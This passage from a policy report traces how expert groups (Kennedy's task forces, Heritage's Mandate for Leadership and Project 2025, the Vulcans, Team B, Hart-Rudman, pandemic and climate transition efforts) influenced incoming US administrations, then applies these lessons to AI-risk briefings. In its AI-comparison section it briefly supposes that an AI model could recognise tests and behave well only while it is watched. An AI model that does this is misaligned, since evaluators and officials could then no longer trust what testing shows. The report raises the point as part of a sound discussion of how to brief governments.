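His model was a group that Kennedy had announced two weeks earlier. In *Press Conference of Senator John F. Kennedy* (1960), Kennedy named Paul Nitze, a former head of policy planning at the State Department, and three others to consult experts from both parties on national security. He told reporters that the group's work was for the period from November to January, so that he could use his first three months in office well, and that he would not use the group for speeches. When a reporter asked what would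 happen to it if Richard Nixon won, Kennedy said only that Nixon might be interested in its judgements.

More task forces followed, both before and after the election. By January, they had sent Kennedy papers on subjects from defence to overcrowded schools (Meisler, 1961, *Task Forces Asked by Kennedy*). Public officials led some, professors led others, and one consisted of a single man.

Three of the four members of the Nitze group joined the administration. Nitze became an assistant secretary of defence, Roswell Gilpatric became the deputy secretary and David Bruce became the ambassador in London. Neustadt kept his professorship and continued to advise from outside. The JFK Library's *Staff memoranda* include papers he wrote as late as November 1963.

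The task forces had mixed results. Kennedy's administration adopted many of James Landis's recommendations on the regulatory agencies. Jerome Wiesner's space report was sceptical about human spaceflight, but Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing a few months later. An official had already noted on 2 February 1961 that Wiesner "disassociates" himself from the report's content (Logsdon, 2010, *Making the Transition*).

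Kennedy might have done much of this without any of them. Meisler noticed that the reports generally followed Kennedy's campaign promises, and Schlesinger writes that Neustadt's book on presidential power supported Kennedy's existing preference for a loosely organised White House. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research centre, also gave confidential advice during the same months. Its *Eisenhower to Kennedy* (2008) quotes Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen as saying that Brookings deserved "a large share of the credit" for the smooth handover.

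The method lasted. In *On Task Forcing*, Glazer (1969) traced the transition task force to Kennedy and noted that Lyndon Johnson and Nixon had also used it. Neustadt later wrote transition memos for Ronald Reagan, Michael Dukakis and Bill Clinton, according to the publisher of Neustadt and Jones's *Preparing to be President* (2000). He could work for both parties because he mostly told presidents how to organise themselves.

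### Mandate for Leadership

In 1980 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank then only seven years old, assembled teams of conservatives to write proposals for the next president covering every major department. According to the encyclopaedia article *Mandate for Leadership*, Heritage approached both the Carter and the Reagan campaigns, and only Reagan's replied. In July his aide Edwin Meese came unexpectedly to a dinner for the team leaders and endorsed the project. According to a Hoover Institution chronology, Heritage presented its proposals to the incoming team on 7 November, three days after the election.

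The full version ran to 3,000 pages in 20 volumes and made about 2,000 recommendations. Education Week (1981) reported that it was on Reagan's desk by the end of his first week, and that a paperback of more than a thousand pages became a Washington bestseller. David Stockman, Reagan's budget director, said it had enabled the administration to "hit the ground running". Heritage's president, Edwin Feulner, thought it helped that the authors "knew how bills are put together" (White, 1981, *Heritage Provides Conservative Blueprint for Education Policy*). White's article, which covers the education proposals, identifies the principal author as an aide to Republican senator Orrin Hatch.

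Some contributors moved into government, including the editor, Charles Heatherly, who went to the Education Department. Observers at the time also credited Feulner's wide circle of personal contacts for Heritage's success, according to White's *Heritage's Influence Is Rooted in Broad Network* (1981).

Heritage's best-known claim is that Reagan adopted or began about 60 per cent of the 2,000 proposals, but the figure has a muddled history. Heritage itself made the first count, in a "report card" on Reagan's first year. Education Week's *Reagan Given Passing Grade By Conservative Think tank* (1981) gives the education score as 58 per cent of 29 recommendations, or about 17. In its draft, Heritage complained that the administration "should and could have accomplished more".

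Heritage later used a lower figure for Reagan's first year as a whole. The Western Journal's *Conservative Heritage Foundation Rates First Year of Trump Admin* puts it at 49 per cent, and Kay James, then Heritage's president, called it "nearly half" in 2020, according to del Guidice's *The Heritage Foundation Releases New 'Mandate for Leadership'* (2020). The round figure of 60 per cent comes from the conservative commentator William F. Buckley, who wrote that Reagan had acted on that share of the suggestions and joked that his presidency was therefore 60 per cent successful. The Heritage Foundation's *Reagan and Heritage* quotes Buckley but gives a higher figure, nearly two-thirds "adopted or attempted".

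On 2,000 proposals, the gap between 49 per cent and two-thirds is about 350 policies. Part of the gap may be due to time, since a president can do more in eight years than in one. The rest may come from the word "attempted", which gives Heritage credit for a bill that Reagan sent to Congress and lost. Heritage loosened the test further in 2018, when it announced that Donald Trump had embraced 64 per cent of its latest 334-item list. The Heritage Foundation's *A Timeline of Heritage Successes* explains that this included anything in his budget, in regulatory guidance or "under consideration", even though a government can drop a proposal after considering it for years.

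Even an accurate count would not show that the book caused the policies. Reagan had campaigned on lower taxes, a larger defence budget and a smaller federal government before the book appeared. Many of its contributors already worked for Republicans in Congress, and some proposals were probably circulating there before Heritage collected them.

### The Vulcans

George W. Bush knew little about foreign policy when he began preparing to run for president, so he chose advisers to teach him. In the summer of 1998 he met Condoleezza Rice, a Soviet specialist who had worked for his father. She led the team, whose members called themselves the Vulcans. MERIP, a research group on the Middle East, dates the team's selection to a meeting that August, more than two years before the election. Because Bush had recruited the advisers, they had no trouble reaching him.

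The original members of the Vulcans included Paul Wolfowitz, Richard Armitage, Stephen Hadley and Robert Zoellick. The journalist James Mann later used the name for a slightly different group that included Dick Cheney, Colin Powell and Donald Rumsfeld, so lists of members vary.

The Vulcans taught Bush and, as the Belfer Center's *Vulcans Forge Bush's Foreign Policy Agenda* noted during the campaign, worked on his foreign policy platform. When Democrats challenged his experience, Bush also pointed to his advisers. Mann writes in the first chapter of his book that Bush's message was less about what he would do than about whom he would appoint.

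Bush kept that promise, and everyone in the original group received a position. Rice became national security adviser with Hadley as her deputy, Wolfowitz became Rumsfeld's deputy at the Pentagon, Armitage became Powell's deputy at the State Department, and Zoellick became trade representative. Cheney was already vice president.

Some of the campaign's promises became policy. Bush had called for missile defence, and in December 2001 he announced that the United States would leave the treaty with Russia that limited it. He had also said in speeches that the country should be humble, was overextended and did not need to spend much more on its armed forces. William Kristol, a neoconservative editor who wanted a more assertive policy, recalled these speeches with some disappointment in *Benevolent Global Hegemony*. He said that nobody who compared them with the Pentagon strategy Wolfowitz had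 worked on in 1992 would conclude that Bush had adopted Wolfowitz's worldview.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the administration adopted a policy of pre-emptive war and invaded Iraq. Mann traces this change to what the advisers had learned over three decades in and around government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *The evolution of America's preemptive-strike policy*. The Foreign Service Journal (2005) reports that some of them had worked together for more than 35 years. If Mann is right, voters could have learned more about the Iraq war from the advisers' careers than from the candidate's speeches.

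The Vulcans were thinking mainly about states. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs* in early 2000, Rice concentrated on Russia, China and hostile governments such as Iraq's, and discussed terrorism mostly as a threat from such governments. An attack by a group without a state did not fit this outlook well. A contributor to History News Network later accused some of the Vulcans of a "fatal obsession" with Iraq. That judgement was made in hindsight, but a team whose members have agreed for decades about what is dangerous will probably be slow to notice other dangers.

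The attacks are the strongest rival explanation for what followed, because they might have pushed a different team towards war too. The Vulcans also did not owe their jobs only to the campaign group, since they were among the most experienced Republicans in their field and another Republican president could well have hired several of them. In *Rise of the Vulcans*, Miller summarises Mann's view that Bush's inexperience made these advisers more powerful. They would presumably have had less influence over a candidate with firm views of his own.

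### Project 2025

For the 2024 election, Heritage ran Project 2025, which combined policy proposals with staff recruitment. Paul Dans, who had worked in the federal personnel office under Trump, directed it, and dozens of conservative organisations contributed. In April 2023, before anyone had won the Republican nomination, they published a new *Mandate for Leadership* of about 920 pages. They also built a database of people who wanted government jobs, trained prospective appointees and prepared a plan for the first 180 days. Heritage never released the plan, but the Center for Progressive Reform's *Project 2025 at 100 Days* says it was widely understood to contain executive orders ready for signature.

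Project 2025 reached Trump mainly through people who had already worked for him. FactCheck.org's *Trump, Project 2025 and the Dismantling of the Administrative State* (2025) found that 32 of the 40 named authors had ties to Trump's administrations or campaigns.

Publishing so early gave opponents more than a year to read the book. Democrats quoted its least popular proposals in advertisements and held up an oversized copy at their convention. On 5 July 2024 Trump wrote that he knew nothing about Project 2025 and had "no idea who is behind it". Two weeks later he told a crowd in Michigan that some of it was "seriously extreme", according to Salon's *Trump's failure hides Project 2025 success* (2026). The head of his transition team said the new administration would not hire anyone connected with the project.

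The ban did not last. By September 2025, FactCheck.org had found that eight of the 40 authors were working or consulting for the executive branch or had been appointed to federal posts, along with several of the book's other contributors. Russell Vought, who wrote the chapter on the president's executive office, returned to run the Office of Management and Budget. Brendan Carr, who wrote about the Federal Communications Commission, became its chairman. Lindsey Burke, who had called for abolishing the Education Department, took a job there.

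Two counts of the adopted proposals come from outside Heritage, though neither is from a neutral party. The Center for Progressive Reform and Governing for Impact, which both oppose Project 2025, track 532 recommended executive actions on domestic policy in 20 agencies. The Center for Progressive Reform's *One Year of Project 2025* reports that the administration had begun or completed 283 of them (53 per cent) after twelve months, up from 28 per cent after 100 days. This count leaves out foreign policy and anything that needs a new law, and actions counted as begun may still need years of work. To repeal a regulation, for example, an agency normally has to publish a proposal, take comments and defend the result in court.

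The volunteers behind the Project 2025 Tracker use a different list. In August 2026 it had 321 objectives, of which they marked 141 as done and 70 as in progress. That makes 44 per cent done, or 66 per cent if objectives in progress count in full. A year earlier, Texas Metro News worked out that the site seemed to count each objective in progress as half done, which would give 55 per cent for August 2026. The press has not always distinguished between these measures. Baio, in *Trump is nearly halfway through Project 2025 agenda*, reported that the president had already implemented nearly half of the plan when he had met 115 of 317 objectives, or 36 per cent.

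The volunteers are also generous about what counts as done. They mark the repeal of the Corporate Transparency Act as complete because the Treasury stopped collecting the data the act requires, though only Congress can repeal an act. They mark the weakening of federal unions as complete, while noting that a court blocked the order. The ratings also depend on which objectives the volunteers list. Daily Dot found that an early version of the site rated the plan for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 50 per cent implemented, with no list of smaller goals to explain the number, although Heritage had called for the bureau's abolition and a judge had blocked the mass layoffs there.

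In June 2026 Heritage also claimed that 53 per cent of Project 2025 was in place. Bloomberg Government's *Over Half of Project 2025 Now in Place, Heritage Foundation Says* (2026) found the figure in a fundraising email and noted that it matched the opponents' count. Heritage did not respond to questions, so it is unclear whether it did its own count or borrowed theirs. The match is limited evidence that the figure is accurate, because both sides want a high number, Heritage to show donors that it succeeds and its opponents to show the public that the plan is under way.

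### Sixty adopted proposals and how many to credit

A made-up example shows why none of these percentages measures influence. A group gives a candidate 100 proposals, 45 of which he already supports. He wins and adopts 60 of the 100, including those 45, and the group announces a success rate of 60 per cent. But he adopted only 15 of the 55 proposals he did not already support, which is 27 per cent.

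Those 15 proposals are the best evidence of the group's influence, but it may have changed fewer than 15 policies. If members of Congress, officials or other think tanks would have persuaded the president to adopt ten of them anyway, the group changed five. It may also have changed more than 15. Presidents never act on many of the positions they hold, and if the president acted on ten of the other 45 proposals only because a draft was ready, the group deserves credit for those ten as well. The group could therefore have changed five of the 60 adopted policies or 25, depending on what would have happened without it.

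A group can also raise its adoption rate by proposing what the candidate already wants. A group that persuaded a hostile president to adopt five of its 100 policies would report 5 per cent, though it might have changed as much as the group that reported 60 per cent.

The Heritage Foundation's Project 2025 recommended reviving Schedule F, an order that would make it easier to dismiss career officials. Trump issued a new version on his first day back in office, but the idea was already his, as he had signed the original order in October 2020. Heritage has a stronger claim to have influenced his policy on federal unions. In March 2025 Trump ended collective bargaining at many agencies through the legal mechanism that Project 2025 had recommended. He may have wanted to do this anyway, but Project 2025 seems to have helped with the method.

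On other matters the administration did not follow the book. Its personnel chapter warned that "simply reducing numbers can actually increase costs", and Banner and Backbone's *The Government Cut People First. Here's What the Record Shows It Cost* argues that the staff cuts of 2025 ran roughly against this advice. The Center for Progressive Reform has good reason to exaggerate Heritage's power, but it describes the book as partly an attempt to influence Trump and partly a guess at what he would do anyway. Kevin Roberts, Heritage's president, spoke of "institutionalizing Trumpism". To measure the project's effect, someone would have to list the positions Trump held before April 2023, remove the matching proposals from the 283, and find out who else was pressing for the rest.

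### Access, drafts and people

Early access was useful in three of the four cases. Rice had more than two years with Bush before his election, Meese gave Heritage his blessing almost four months before Reagan's election, and Neustadt met Kennedy seven weeks before Kennedy's. The exception was Project 2025, whose candidate publicly rejected it four months before the vote and then hired the people who wrote it. They did not need the campaign's approval because they had known him for years. Access can also be a sign of existing agreement. Carter's campaign did not reply to Heritage, and it is hard to imagine that a warmer response would have made Carter support the book.

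Preparing drafts in advance mostly helps a new administration act faster. Drafts work best when the president already agrees with them and can act alone, which is why so much of Project 2025's early progress came through executive orders. Wiesner had a finished report and a post as Kennedy's science adviser, but neither was enough to dissuade Kennedy once he wanted to go to the Moon. Drafts can also hurt a candidate politically if they are made public. Heritage published its Project 2025 book eighteen months before the election, which forced its own candidate to denounce it. Neustadt avoided this risk by giving his memo to one man.

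People in Washington like to say that personnel is policy, meaning that the choice of officials affects policy more than any paper does. The Vulcans are the best evidence for this. They left no big book of proposals, but their older ideas became government policy when events made the campaign's promises outdated. Vought, as budget director, could act on his own chapter. Other groups have also relied on personnel, including the Committee on the Present Danger, whose members took posts under Reagan, and the Climate 21 Project, which recruited former officials to write memos for Joe Biden's transition.

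The evidence is weaker than the slogan suggests, though. A president appoints people who share his views, so an appointment may result from his policy rather than cause it. In both Heritage cases, many of the same people wrote the papers and took the jobs, so it is nearly impossible to separate the effect of the papers from the effect of the appointments. Neustadt influenced Kennedy for three years without a full-time post. The most defensible claim is that papers matter most in the first weeks, when a new government needs something to sign, and that people matter more after that, because they can respond to events the papers didn't cover. This would apply strongly to AI, where a description of the best models written in August 2028 may be out of date by the inauguration.

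All four groups also worked for candidates who won. Neustadt wrote for Dukakis as well, and Dukakis lost in 1988. Heritage published a new edition of its book in July 2020, and Trump lost that November. Groups like these can do equally good work for a losing candidate and have no results to count, so anyone who judges the method by its famous successes will expect too much from it.

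## What happened when experts warned new governments of rare disasters?

Heritage and the Vulcans mostly helped presidents do what they already wanted. Experts who warn of a rare disaster have a harder task, because they are asking a new government to spend time and money on something few voters have mentioned and that may not happen during its term. In three American cases, experts warned about Soviet military power, attacks on US soil and pandemics. In a fourth, experts prepared a new president to act on climate change. Climate change is neither rare nor sudden, but the case is a useful comparison because the president had already accepted the warning.

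### Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger

In 1976 George H. W. Bush, then director of the CIA, let panels of outside experts, later known as Team B, study the agency's secret intelligence on the Soviet Union and write estimates to compete with those of its own analysts. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led the panel on Soviet aims, which concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority over the United States and would not accept parity.

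According to the Los Angeles Times (1993), Pipes and two colleagues, Paul Nitze and William Van Cleave, also helped lead the Committee on the Present Danger, a private group that made much the same case in public. Nitze had led Kennedy's national security group in 1960. The committee's founding statement warned of a "Soviet drive for dominance based upon an unparalleled military buildup". Team B's reports were classified, so readers could not check the committee's claims against them.

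The committee announced its formation in November 1976, days after Jimmy Carter won the presidency, and spent much of his term fighting SALT II, a treaty to limit both countries' long-range nuclear weapons. Its members feared that arms control would lock the United States into an inferior position. They published pamphlets and position papers and paid for opinion polls, according to the Hoover Institution. The Senate never ratified the treaty, but the committee was not solely responsible, because Carter himself asked for a delay after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979.

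During the 1980 campaign, the newspaper article *Reagan Advisers Hold Somber View of Soviet Intentions* reported that the intelligence agencies and even Carter had come to accept Team B's main conclusion about Soviet aims. By then, members of Team B were advising Ronald Reagan, who had joined the committee himself.

Many of the committee's members followed Reagan into government, though sources differ on how many. The Washington Free Beacon's *National Security Group Reestablished With Focus on China Threat* reports that the committee had a board of 141 and that 33 members held important national security posts under Reagan. *Committee on the Present Danger*, from Militarist Monitor, a site critical of the group, states that 46 members advised his transition team. Both figures may be right, since many people who advise a transition never take a job. Pipes joined the National Security Council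 staff, and Nitze negotiated with the Soviet Union over nuclear missiles.

Team B was less successful at describing the threat. Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes a critic who complained that the team had counted Soviet missiles, tanks and soldiers but ignored the quality of the weapons and the soldiers' "morale, leadership, alcoholism, or training". The team also made an argument that nobody could refute, because it counted a lack of evidence in favour of the threat. When it found no sign of a new Soviet system for detecting American submarines, it suggested that the Soviet navy might already have deployed one that the United States had missed.

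In 1993 Congress's auditors concluded that the Pentagon had overstated parts of the Soviet threat when it argued for new nuclear weapons. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's defence secretary for most of his presidency, replied that officials in his position should always assume the worst case. That rule makes sense only if overreacting does little harm, however appealing it is when a mistake could be fatal. The weapons of the 1980s were expensive, and each side's build-up gave the other a reason to continue.

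The choice of experts probably contributed to the error. Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* quotes the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*' objection that every member of Pipes's panel had made a career of viewing the Soviet Union "with alarm". The exercise was held because the CIA's analysts may have been too relaxed, but a panel with no dissenters was likely to err in the other direction. Reagan later hired some of its members because he agreed with them, so their appointments are not evidence that they were right about the Soviet army.

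### The Hart-Rudman commission

In 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen set up a commission to review how the United States organised its national security. Two former senators, the Democrat Gary Hart and the Republican Warren Rudman, chaired it. In September 1999 the commission warned that "Americans will likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers". It published its final report on 31 January 2001, eleven days after George W. Bush took office.

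Hart later told a Senate committee, in *Testimony of Gary Hart* (2001), that the 14 members, all former public officials, had unanimously agreed on 50 recommendations. The most important was to create a National Homeland Security Agency, which would combine the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) with the Customs Service, the Border Patrol and the Coast Guard. More than 40 agencies or parts of agencies shared the job of protecting the country, and Hart argued that no White House "Czar" could coordinate them.

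The commission had better access than most outsiders get. Hart and Rudman personally briefed Condoleezza Rice, Donald Rumsfeld and Colin Powell, according to *Condi Rice's Other Wake-up Call* (Talbot, 2004). Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill for a homeland security agency on 21 March (Congressional Research Service, 2004). Two weeks later, Hart, Rudman and another commissioner, Lee Hamilton, testified at the Senate hearing *Homeland Defense* (U.S. Senate, 2001).

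None of this produced a law or an agency before September. In May Bush asked Dick Cheney to study how well the country could respond to an attack, which put off a decision on the commission's plan. Hart says that he repeated the recommendations to Rice a few days before 11 September and that the administration never followed them up. He has an interest in saying he was ignored, but others describe the same indifference. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Alarms Unheeded* quotes the commissioner Leslie Gelb, who recalled that "hardly anyone" in Washington or the mainstream press paid attention to the final report. It also quotes a journalist who was too busy with other stories, including the Clinton–Lewinsky scandal, to interview a member of a government terrorism commission whom he knew.

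When the attacks came, Congress already had a design for a homeland security department. On 8 October Bush instead created a White House office for homeland security, the kind of arrangement Hart had just told the Senate would fail. Three days later, Senators Joseph Lieberman and Arlen Specter introduced a bill for a full department. According to an official history by the Department of Homeland Security, the bill followed the commission's recommendations and resembled Thornberry's. Bush resisted a department at first but proposed one in June 2002. Congress passed the law that November, and the department opened on 24 January 2003, according to its *Department Celebrates Five Years* (2008).

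The commission was right about the general danger, but its warning gave Bush little reason to hurry. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense* explains that the commission described threats over the next 25 years, so an attack in 2020 would have fit the prediction as well as one in 2001.

Its main proposal would also have come too late. Only 223 days passed between the final report and the attacks, whereas the department took fifteen months to open after Lieberman introduced his bill, even with the public demanding action. Hart had also specified that the agency should not collect intelligence or be responsible for counter-terrorism, the functions most likely to catch the hijackers. Bush could have met some smaller requests within weeks, such as assigning an intelligence officer to threats against the homeland, and that might have helped, though nobody can say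 how much.

Washington produces many reports about dangers, and people remember Hart-Rudman because the attack happened. Almost nobody remembers the reports about disasters that never came, so the commission's correct warning is a poor guide to how often such commissions are right.

### The pandemic exercise of January 2017

A 2016 law required the outgoing administration to run emergency exercises for its successors. On 13 January 2017, a week before Donald Trump's first inauguration, Barack Obama's officials spent about three hours with 30 members of the incoming team. The White House's *Readout of the Principal-Level Transition Exercise* (2017) lists everyone who took part, including most of Trump's choices for the Cabinet. Lisa Monaco, Obama's homeland security adviser, led the session and had chosen to include a pandemic scenario.

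In the scenario, a new influenza strain, H9N2, had spread to cities such as London and Seoul, some countries had banned travel, and hospitals in Asia could not cope. Then cases appeared in California and Texas. According to Politico's *Before Trump's inauguration, a warning* (2020), the incoming officials heard that they might run short of ventilators and antiviral drugs and that a unified national response would be "paramount". In an essay on the website of the consultancy WestExec, Monaco recalls that the scenario also included plunging stock prices and a vaccine many months away. Participants also had to cover a hurricane, a cyberattack and a terrorist bombing in the same three hours.

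Some participants took the session seriously, including Tom Bossert, Monaco's successor, who helped lead the discussion. Obama's officials thought others had come only because they had to. Several people told Politico that Wilbur Ross, the incoming commerce secretary, appeared to doze, which his department denied. Sean Spicer, Trump's first press secretary, said the session had felt very theoretical. A former senior Trump official who attended did not know whether Trump had ever heard about it. Most of the unflattering details come from Obama's former officials, who were attacking Trump's response to COVID-19 when they gave these accounts. Even so, none of Politico's sources claimed that one meeting could have changed the course of the pandemic.

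By the spring of 2020, only eight of the 30 trainees still worked for Trump, according to Brookings' *How instability and high turnover on the Trump staff hindered the response*. Politico estimated that slightly fewer had left, about two-thirds. The departures mattered more than their number suggests because they included Bossert and Tom Price, Trump's first health secretary. Those who stayed included the secretaries of education, housing and transportation.

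Brookings also counted the people who had held 11 White House jobs relevant to a pandemic. By December 2019, 32 people had held them under Trump, compared with 19 under Obama and 16 under Bush at the same point in their first terms. Excluding the first person in each job, that is 21 replacements under Trump, eight under Obama and five under Bush. In 2018 John Bolton, then the national security adviser, forced Bossert out and replaced his post with a more junior version in the National Security Council. Brookings calls turnover one of the most compelling reasons for the administration's poor response. But by several accounts Trump also had little interest in preparing for pandemics, and the Brookings figures can't separate the effect of that from the effect of turnover.

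### The playbook

Obama's officials had left a written plan, which can remain available after the people who attended a meeting have gone. The National Security Council's 69-page *Playbook for early response to high-consequence emerging infectious disease threats* (2016) listed, for each stage of an outbreak, the questions officials should ask, the agencies that could answer them and the decisions that might need to go to the White House. It included novel coronaviruses among the viruses that should cause concern.

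In May 2020 the Senate majority leader, Mitch McConnell, claimed that Obama's team had left no pandemic "game plan". KFF Health News' *Evidence Shows Obama Team Left A Pandemic 'Game Plan' For Trump Administration* rated the claim plainly false, and McConnell withdrew it. The Trump administration then argued that it had replaced Obama's playbook with something better. At a White House briefing, the press secretary, Kayleigh McEnany, called the playbook a "thin packet of paper" and held up two substitutes: a 2018 Pandemic Crisis Action Plan and a report on Crimson Contagion, a large exercise in August 2019. The report described what had gone wrong in the exercise, and the health department completed it only in January 2020, when the virus was already spreading. When reporters asked whether the new documents called for more testing and protective equipment, McEnany did not answer directly.

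The administration did not follow its replacement plan either. According to FEMA's *Initial Assessment Report Key Findings and Recommendations*, the 2018 plan put the health department in charge of a pandemic, and Trump confirmed this on 13 March 2020. Five days later, he told FEMA to take over. FEMA had no current, comprehensive plan for leading the response.

Following Obama's pandemic playbook might not have helped much. A group of scholars led by Philip Zelikow, who had directed the 9/11 Commission, examined the response to COVID-19 and wrote that the playbook "did not actually diagram any plays" and was "a blank page" on how to contain a pandemic (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the COVID War*, 2023). KFF Health News wrote that it gave exact steps, but the text mostly supports Zelikow's group. In it, the National Security Council told officials to ask how a virus spreads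 and whether treatments exist, and to look early at the supply of medicines and the need for money. It did not explain how to produce millions of tests. A team that followed the checklist in January 2020 might have noticed shortages sooner, but it would still have had to invent most of the response.

The government has since repeated much of this history. Joe Biden's administration set up a White House pandemic office, which had 15 staff at its peak in 2024 and wrote a new playbook. In January 2025, his officials held another two-hour exercise, and most of Trump's Cabinet nominees attended, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). By mid-2025, the office was empty. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports that the administration put one official in charge of it in July 2026, with no other staff, and that former officials were unsure whether anyone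 was following the playbook. One of them said constant turnover had delayed rules on dangerous virus research, which were long overdue.

### The Climate 21 Project

Biden had campaigned on climate change, so climate experts in 2020 did not need to convince him that the danger was real. Tim Profeta and Christy Goldfuss, who led the Climate 21 Project, could also cite a national climate assessment by more than 300 experts. In their letter to the transition team, they concentrated on helping the new administration act quickly (Profeta and Goldfuss, 2020).

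The Climate 21 Project drew on more than 150 people with senior government experience, including nine former cabinet appointees. It sent the transition 13 memos on 11 offices and agencies, according to Duke University's Sanford School, though the project itself now counts 12. The memos explained how to use budgets, staff and existing legal powers so that officials could start work without waiting for Congress. They did not set out a policy agenda.

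Scientific American's *Biden Stocks Transition Teams with Climate Experts* reported in November 2020 that members of the transition team had written part of the plan. Joseph Goffman, for example, sat on the project's steering committee and on the transition's team for the Environmental Protection Agency, and later ran the agency's air office. Robert Bonnie, who co-wrote the agriculture memo, became a senior climate adviser at the Agriculture Department. Because they took their knowledge into government themselves, its use didn't depend on other officials reading the plan.

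The project's most visible proposal was a National Climate Council in the White House with the same standing as the National Economic Council, according to E&E News. Biden instead created an Office of Domestic Climate Policy under Gina McCarthy, a former head of the Environmental Protection Agency. She also chaired a task force of senior officials from across the government, as the American Institute of Physics reported. He set up both bodies in an executive order a week after taking office. This arrangement closely resembled the proposal, but it is hard to tell whether the project influenced it, because Biden had promised to make climate a priority and might have created such an office anyway.

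The arrangement ended when its sponsor left office, because Trump revoked the order on his first day back in 2025. The Department of Homeland Security, which was created by an act of Congress, has lasted through several changes of president.

### Attention, timing, memory and drafts

| Warning | Public attention beforehand | When it reached a new government | Who kept the knowledge | What was ready to use |
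| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet threat | High, and the committee raised it | Years before Reagan's election | Members who took posts | A general position, with few detailed plans |
| Attacks on US soil | Low | Eleven days after the inauguration | Former officials outside government, and a few legislators | A design for an agency, soon a bill |
| Pandemic | Low | One week before the inauguration | Mostly people who soon left | A checklist |
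| Climate change | High among Biden's voters | Eight days after the election | Authors who took posts | Memos for each agency |

Public attention seems to have mattered most. The pandemic team and Hart-Rudman had ample access to senior officials, but voters were not asking about the risks they described. Hart-Rudman's proposal was the same in October 2001 as in January, but by then the public was paying attention. The main reason to draft legislation on a subject voters are ignoring is that legislators may need it later, when they have no time to write a good bill.

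The pandemic exercise had the worst timing because it came a week before an inauguration, when incoming officials are preparing for confirmation hearings and learning the names of their departments' offices. Hart-Rudman arrived only slightly later but gave Congress something to work on for months. The Committee on the Present Danger had four years to persuade Reagan and his circle, so they needed no briefing by the time they took office.

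Institutional memory depends on people staying in government or written plans staying in use. Members of Team B and people who wrote Climate 21 kept their ideas in government by taking jobs there, but this works only while a sympathetic president is in office. Career officials stay longer, and Profeta and Goldfuss advised Biden's team to involve them early. The pandemic exercise might have had a more lasting effect if more of the people learning from it had been career officials.

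### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI risk resembles the pandemic and terrorism cases in some ways. Few voters rank the loss of human control over AI among their main worries, and officials who learn about it in January 2029 may have left by 2031. An incident could also revive an old proposal, as the 2001 attacks did. The attack on Hugging Face has already led to new bills in Congress.

The comparison with climate change is weaker, because AI experts do not agree on the size of the danger. Profeta and Goldfuss could cite an extensively peer-reviewed assessment. A president who hears an alarming briefing on AI can easily find a qualified researcher who thinks it is nonsense. Agreement would not guarantee action, just as it did not when health experts broadly agreed that another pandemic would come, but disagreement gives a busy government a good excuse to wait.

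Team B may be the closest match to AI risk briefings. Its members tried to infer an opponent's future strength and hidden intentions from incomplete evidence, and some AI researchers face a similar problem. A model that behaves well in every test may be safe, or it may have recognised the tests and behaved accordingly. An expert who treats good behaviour as a sign of successful deception repeats Team B's mistake about Soviet submarines. AI researchers have one large advantage over Team B, because they can run the same model thousands of times, change the conditions and publish the results. They should tell officials which result would make them less worried. It would also help to bring a well-informed sceptic to the briefing, which Pipes's panel lacked.

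AI also changes faster than pandemic threats do. The 2016 playbook still named the right family of viruses in 2020. An AI playbook from early 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, would have been little use to someone facing hundreds of hacking agents four years later. Its questions might have stayed useful longer than its answers, because officials will still need to know who can order a company to shut down a model and which agency has staff who can tell whether it complied. A list of questions was a weakness in a pandemic plan because epidemiologists already knew many of the answers. In an AI playbook, the questions may be the part worth keeping, provided that a named office updates the rest.

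The government also knows less about AI than it did about the other dangers. Team B worked from CIA files, and Obama's officials had managed the response to Ebola. The companies that build advanced AI hold much of the evidence about it, so an outgoing administration can hand over only what those companies have disclosed.

The next handover exercise is due before the inauguration in January 2029. The law requires the outgoing administration to hold one but does not specify the scenarios, which is why Monaco could add a pandemic. So whoever wins the election, experts who want the new team to rehearse an AI emergency will have to persuade Trump's officials.

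## How did AI risk reach candidates and new governments from 2016 to 2025?

AI experts can learn from three American presidential transitions, in 2016–17, 2020–21 and 2024–25, and from Britain's change of government in 2024. The experts' proposals, the ideas politicians took in and the policies governments enacted often differed greatly.

### The Obama reports of 2016

On 12 October 2016, less than four weeks before the presidential election, Barack Obama's White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Officials on a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), which coordinates science policy across the government, wrote the report. According to the NSTC, it drew on five public workshops that the White House science office held with universities and other organisations. One, in Pittsburgh, was about safety and control, which gave researchers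 an official place to raise concerns about those subjects.

Some of their concerns reached the final text. EPIC's *White House Releases Reports on Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) quotes the conclusion that practitioners must keep AI systems "governable" and their operation "consistent with human values and aspirations". But the officials thought machines with general, human-like intelligence were decades away, as Conditt (2016) noted in *US Government getting serious about artificial intelligence in newly released report*. They concluded that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on policy for now. Obama seemed to think voters would agree. In an interview quoted by Robohub, he said most people were worrying about whether a machine would take their job, not about the "singularity", a hypothetical point at which machines escape human control.

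His staff returned to the subject of jobs in the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which they released on 20 December, six weeks after Donald Trump won the election. Trump's team showed little interest. In March 2017 his treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, said that the loss of jobs to AI was 50 to 100 years away and not on his radar. The White House science office had no confirmed director until January 2019.

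A research plan released alongside the October report did better. Trump's officials updated it in 2019 and kept safety among its goals. That year, Trump also issued his first executive order on AI, which launched the American AI Initiative. In *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority*, Grant counts the order among the "big strides" of Trump's first term. Agencies that fund research need a plan whoever is president, which probably explains why the research plan survived. Bad timing hurt the rest, but it also contained no urgent safety request for Trump to reject.

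### A commission and the people who left it for the White House

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. The commissioners published their final report on 1 March 2021, 40 days after Joe Biden's inauguration. They mainly feared that China would overtake the United States, and they asked for more research money, more technical staff in government and tighter controls on chip-making equipment. On safety, they wanted better testing and a clear statement that only humans may decide to use nuclear weapons. They said little about losing control of advanced AI.

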